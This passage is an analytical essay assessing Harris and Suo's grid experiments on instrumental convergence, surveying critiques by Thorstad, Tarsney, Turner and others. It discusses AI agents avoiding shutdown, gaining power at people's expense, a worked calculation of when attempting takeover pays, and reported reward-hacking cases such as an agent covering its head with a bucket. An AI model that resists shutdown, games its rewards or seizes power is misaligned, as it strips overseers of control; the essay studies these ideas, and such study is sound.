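Harris and Suo designed their experiments to investigate *instrumental convergence*, the thesis that agents with very different final goals tend to seek the same means, such as resources, information and their own survival. An agent that wants to cure cancer and one that wants to make paperclips will both do better if nobody switches them off. Stephen Omohundro set out the thesis in 2008 and the philosopher Nick Bostrom did so in 2012, and it became one of the main reasons for expecting advanced AI to seek power over people. In the opening post of *Experiments in instrumental convergence*, Harris and Suo call their results direct experimental evidence for the thesis.

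Getting from a negative POWER correlation on a grid to rivalry between people and AI takes several steps:

1. When two agents have unrelated goals, the situations that are good for one tend to be bad for the other, averaged over the goals each might have.
2. People and AI systems resemble H and A closely enough for this to be true of them as well.
3. Unless somebody prevents it, an AI system's goals will be roughly unrelated to people's goals.
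4. The AI system will act on its valuations and gain power at people's expense.
5. It will take so much power that people permanently lose control of their future.

Competition by default requires the first four steps, and a catastrophe requires all five. Harris and Suo tested only the first step, in a few small worlds.

### A person who never adapts

The result depends heavily on the assumption that H stops learning before A starts, so that H never adjusts to anything A has learned. Real people would notice that an AI system was getting in their way and change their plans. In the earlier calculation for short-sighted agents on the three-by-three grid, α was about −0.6 when H never foresaw A's replies and 0 when it always did. If H foresees them for half of all pairs of goals, α is about −0.27, and A's extra options harm H half as much as when H never foresees them.

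A, however, knows H's policy perfectly. The same calculation suggests that a less well-informed AI would be more of a rival. When neither agent could predict the other, α was close to −1, because A also did worse when H had more options. An AI system that couldn't predict people would therefore have a reason to restrict them that A lacks when it knows exactly what H will do.

Readers questioned these assumptions in the comments. One, mentioned earlier, asked whether two agents that want the same house built might still fight over resources. Harris and Suo answered that their setup avoids imperfect information on both sides, since A learns with full knowledge of H's policy and H learns without considering that A might exist. α couldn't detect such a fight anyway, because it is always 1 for agents with identical goals, even if they waste most of their reward fighting.

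Another reader asked about chess and Go, where a player with well-placed pieces seems powerful because they can respond to whatever the opponent does, even though each player's only goal is to win. Harris and Suo could say little about this, because the only chess match that fits their framework is a person against a superintelligent AI. They suspected that POWER would still identify positions with many available moves if one player moved at random and the other had varied goals for the pieces. But that would again remove the opponent's ability to adapt, which is much of what makes chess competitive.

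A commenter doubted that AI would learn far faster than people in the short term. In reply, the researchers conceded that their model suits the limiting case and not the transition. Their experiments thus provide little evidence about the period in which people could still change AI systems or their own habits.

### When few outcomes matter

Harris and Suo also gave every joint state its own random reward. As shown earlier, the conflict disappears if neither agent's reward depends on the other's position. It also nearly disappears, at least for short-sighted agents, if rewards are rare.

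Suppose each joint state is worth 1 to an agent with probability p and 0 otherwise, and each agent has two options. A's second option then raises A's average reward by p(1 − p) and lowers H's by p²(1 − p)². H loses only when one of its options pays off only if A takes its first option, and the other pays off only if A takes its second. With p = 1/2, H loses 1/16. With p = 1/100, it loses about 1/10,000, or half a percent of its reward.

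On the three-by-three grid, the same method gives an α of about −0.4 if one joint state in ten is rewarding, and −0.05 if one in a hundred is. Real goals probably resemble the sparse case more than the uniform one. This calculation doesn't cover far-sighted agents, which might still come into conflict over rare rewards because they have time to travel to them.

### Are an AI system's goals unrelated to ours?

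Harris and Suo use "default" to mean that nobody has tried to align the agents' goals. Developers do try, and on the small grid even slight success matters, since giving A the human's goals in one draw out of five brought α to about zero. The relevant question is how far training moves an AI system away from the case of unrelated goals.

Turner and colleagues, whose theorems concern a single agent, count goals by swapping rewards between states. For any goal that makes shutting down best, many swaps produce a goal that makes staying active better, because an active agent has more states available to it. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) objects to this way of counting because an agent pursues its own goal, not the swapped versions. Someone who helps an old lady across the street might value helping her at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping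 the numbers gives the values of a robber, but that doesn't mean the person could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder as options increases the number of criminal value systems without making them much more likely.

The share of goals that favor an outcome also depends on how finely one divides up the world. Suppose a far-sighted agent must settle in one of four states, one of which is shutdown. If the states have independent random rewards, shutdown is best for one goal in four. If we replace shutdown with 27 states in which the agent harmlessly counts sheep and which it can never leave, one of those 27 is best for 27 goals in 30. By the same reasoning, most agents would then choose to count sheep permanently.

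Thorstad calls this place Dreamland and argues that defenders of the theorems face a dilemma. If they accept the count, they must also accept that there is an easy way to make dangerous agents harmless. If they answer that a sophisticated agent would value all the sheep-counting states about equally, they can't infer much from counting states.

The second answer seems right, but it also raises a problem for the two-agent result. On Harris and Suo's grid, A's extra options reduce H's POWER only because H values the resulting joint states differently from one another.

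Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, gives a better reason to consider random goals: they represent our ignorance of what an AI system will want. Developers may find it hard to be confident that training has removed a tendency to seek power. Even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent system had this tendency would be more than enough to worry about. This is a reasonable case for caution, but Tarsney does not claim that real systems' goals will be anything like random.

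Training sometimes produces the wrong goals. Thorstad describes an agent that was rewarded for reducing the number of visibly dry tomato plants and learned to put a bucket over its head. Another learned to open chests with keys, but when keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. Thorstad considers such errors far too small to support fears of catastrophe and expects them to become rarer as systems train in more varied situations. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused. But a refusal in conversation is weak evidence of how a system would act during a long task with real consequences.

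Turner's later warning against treating rewards as goals, in the article by Stavrianos and Turner, is also relevant to this step. There, Turner compares a reward to a learning rate for a single piece of training data. A robot rewarded for picking up litter gets better at finding and collecting litter, but doesn't necessarily care about the reward itself. The writer gwern disagrees, arguing that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms, according to *when is reward ever the optimization target*.

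This dispute affects only the wider argument, not α. Defenders of that argument can replace "reward" with whatever goals a trained system turns out to have. But they then need evidence about which goals training produces, and results about randomly drawn reward functions don't provide it. Turner and colleagues left the step from optimal policies to learned ones for future research.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) questions whether an intelligent agent would have one overriding goal. People put themselves first in some situations and care more about other people, animals or nature in others, and AI systems learn from texts that express all these values. Harris and Suo's model still applies to an agent with several aims if it always weighs them the same way, because it then has, in effect, one reward function. An agent whose priorities shift unpredictably is harder to fit into the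 model.

### From useful power to rivalry

Power might be useful to an AI system that doesn't seek it, even if the system's goals were unrelated to ours. Thorstad could use money for many goals but wouldn't rob a bank, even with no risk of getting caught, because other people's welfare and the rule of law matter too. POWER measures how useful a position is, so a negative α is evidence about usefulness, and predicting what agents will do requires a further argument.

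Tarsney supplies part of that argument. In Tarsney's framework, an agent's position determines which *lotteries* (probability distributions over final outcomes) it can bring about. One position gives more power than another if it offers all the same lotteries and at least one more. Tarsney proves that an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the more powerful position. If the larger set of lotteries extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it. Surviving normally gives an agent more power in this sense, because an agent that no longer exists is left with a single lottery, which it could usually have brought about by surviving and doing nothing.

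The tendency to prefer positions with more options can be quite weak when the positions lead to different outcomes. Suppose one position leads to five outcomes and another to three different ones, and each agent's goal assigns independent random values to all eight. The position with five outcomes is better for five goals in eight, so three agents in eight would choose the position with three.

Many real choices are between options that each open some possibilities and close others, and it may then be impossible to rank the options by power without knowing more about the agent's goals. Tarsney's proof uses a choice that we can illustrate with four outcomes. One option lets the agent choose an outcome to rule out, leaving the other three equally likely. The other lets it choose an outcome and raise its chance to 1/2, leaving each of the rest with a chance of 1/6.

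| What the agent values | Rule out one outcome | Favour one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Three outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| One outcome worth 1, three worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that is easy to please wants to avoid the worst outcome, while one that is hard to please wants a better chance of the best. Harris and Suo can rank every joint state only because they choose the distribution of goals in advance. Tarsney's objection also applies to the two-agent result, because a different distribution could change both agents' POWER and the correlation between them.

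The philosopher Dmitri Gallow, whose argument Thorstad and Tarsney both discuss, also finds that random goals create only biases towards certain choices. One is a bias towards keeping options open, but Gallow argues that disempowering people could close off options by leaving an agent with fewer others to interact with. *The Veto Variable* (2026) replies without using random goals. It treats the possibility of human override as a disadvantage to an agent whatever its goal, and derives the direction of the incentive from premises about the agent's persistence. But it concedes that knowing the direction of the incentive without its size is not enough to predict what an agent will do.

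Whether an agent that gains power must take it from others is a separate question. Tarsney imagines friends ordering pizza who would all accept anyone's choice of toppings. Each has absolute power over the pizza, and nobody's power reduces anyone else's. But when people want different things and won't give way, power becomes at least partly rivalrous. Tarsney leaves to future research the question of when agents with many different goals would have reason to disempower others.

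Thorstad complains that Turner and colleagues mostly prove results about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, then conjecture without much argument that agents would accumulate resources to others' detriment. Harris and Suo's two-agent experiments address this gap more directly than the single-agent theorems do, and they show that one agent's freedom can lower another's prospects. When the agents can overlap, though, A has almost nothing to gain by weakening H, because H's position barely affects A's POWER. The blocked corridor is the best example of an AI with a reason to restrict a person, and it required physical contact, far-sighted agents and a maze with a suitable dead end.

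### How much power would it take?

An AI system might compete with people without endangering them, just as many people compete for jobs without trying to rule the world. Thorstad argues that fears of catastrophe require a much stronger claim, that a wide range of agents would seek power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. α can't support that claim because it doesn't measure how much POWER H loses. In the earlier maze comparison, H lost only about 4% of its POWER.

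A model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares comes closer to the catastrophic claim. In it, an agent moves resources between regions of the universe to maximise the total value it assigns to all of them. If the agent doesn't care about one region, it takes that region's resources whenever they are useful elsewhere. Even if it does care, it will take them when doing so gains it more elsewhere than the difference in value between the region's best and worst states. This conflict is over limited resources, so it is closer to the harvesting experiments than to Harris and Suo's grid, where nothing runs out.

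Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, finds this plausible but unsurprising, comparing it to grinding up coffee beans every morning because one cares little for them. Designers would presumably make the agent value the human region highly, and it would then bring resources into that region. They could also limit how much the agent values gains elsewhere, or forbid some trade-offs outright. Defenders can reply that a more capable agent has more to gain elsewhere, so a level of concern that restrains a weak system may not restrain a strong one. Whether designers can reliably build in enough concern, or a firm limit, depends on training, which the model doesn't cover.

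Thorstad also raises what critics call the wise fool problem, which is that in many arguments, the AI is clever enough to overpower humanity but too simple-minded to understand why it shouldn't. Defenders of these arguments can answer that an AI could understand the reason and still not act on it. In Harris and Suo's experiments, the one with limited understanding is instead the human, H, who never notices that A has learned anything.

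Tarsney thinks that instrumental convergence is most useful for predicting the behaviour of agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power (the ability to bring about almost any outcome). Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of achieving its goal if it leaves people in charge, a 99% chance if it successfully takes over, and no chance if it tries and fails. Trying is the better option if the risk of failure is below about 49%. If the agent already has a 95% chance under human control, the risk must be below about 4%. So an AI system might have little reason to seize power if it can get most of what it wants without doing so. Tarsney adds that in a world of many powerful actors, where nobody can hope for absolute power and seeking it is risky, instrumental convergence may be of relatively little use for predicting what agents do.

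Harris and Suo concede that their model suits only the limiting case of a dominant AI. Tarsney also focuses on a dominant AI, but A has far less than the nearly absolute power that makes Tarsney's predictions strongest. A dominates only through what it knows and when it learns. On the open grid, it can choose among at most five joint states at each step, and it can influence H's movements only through H's fixed reactions to A's position.
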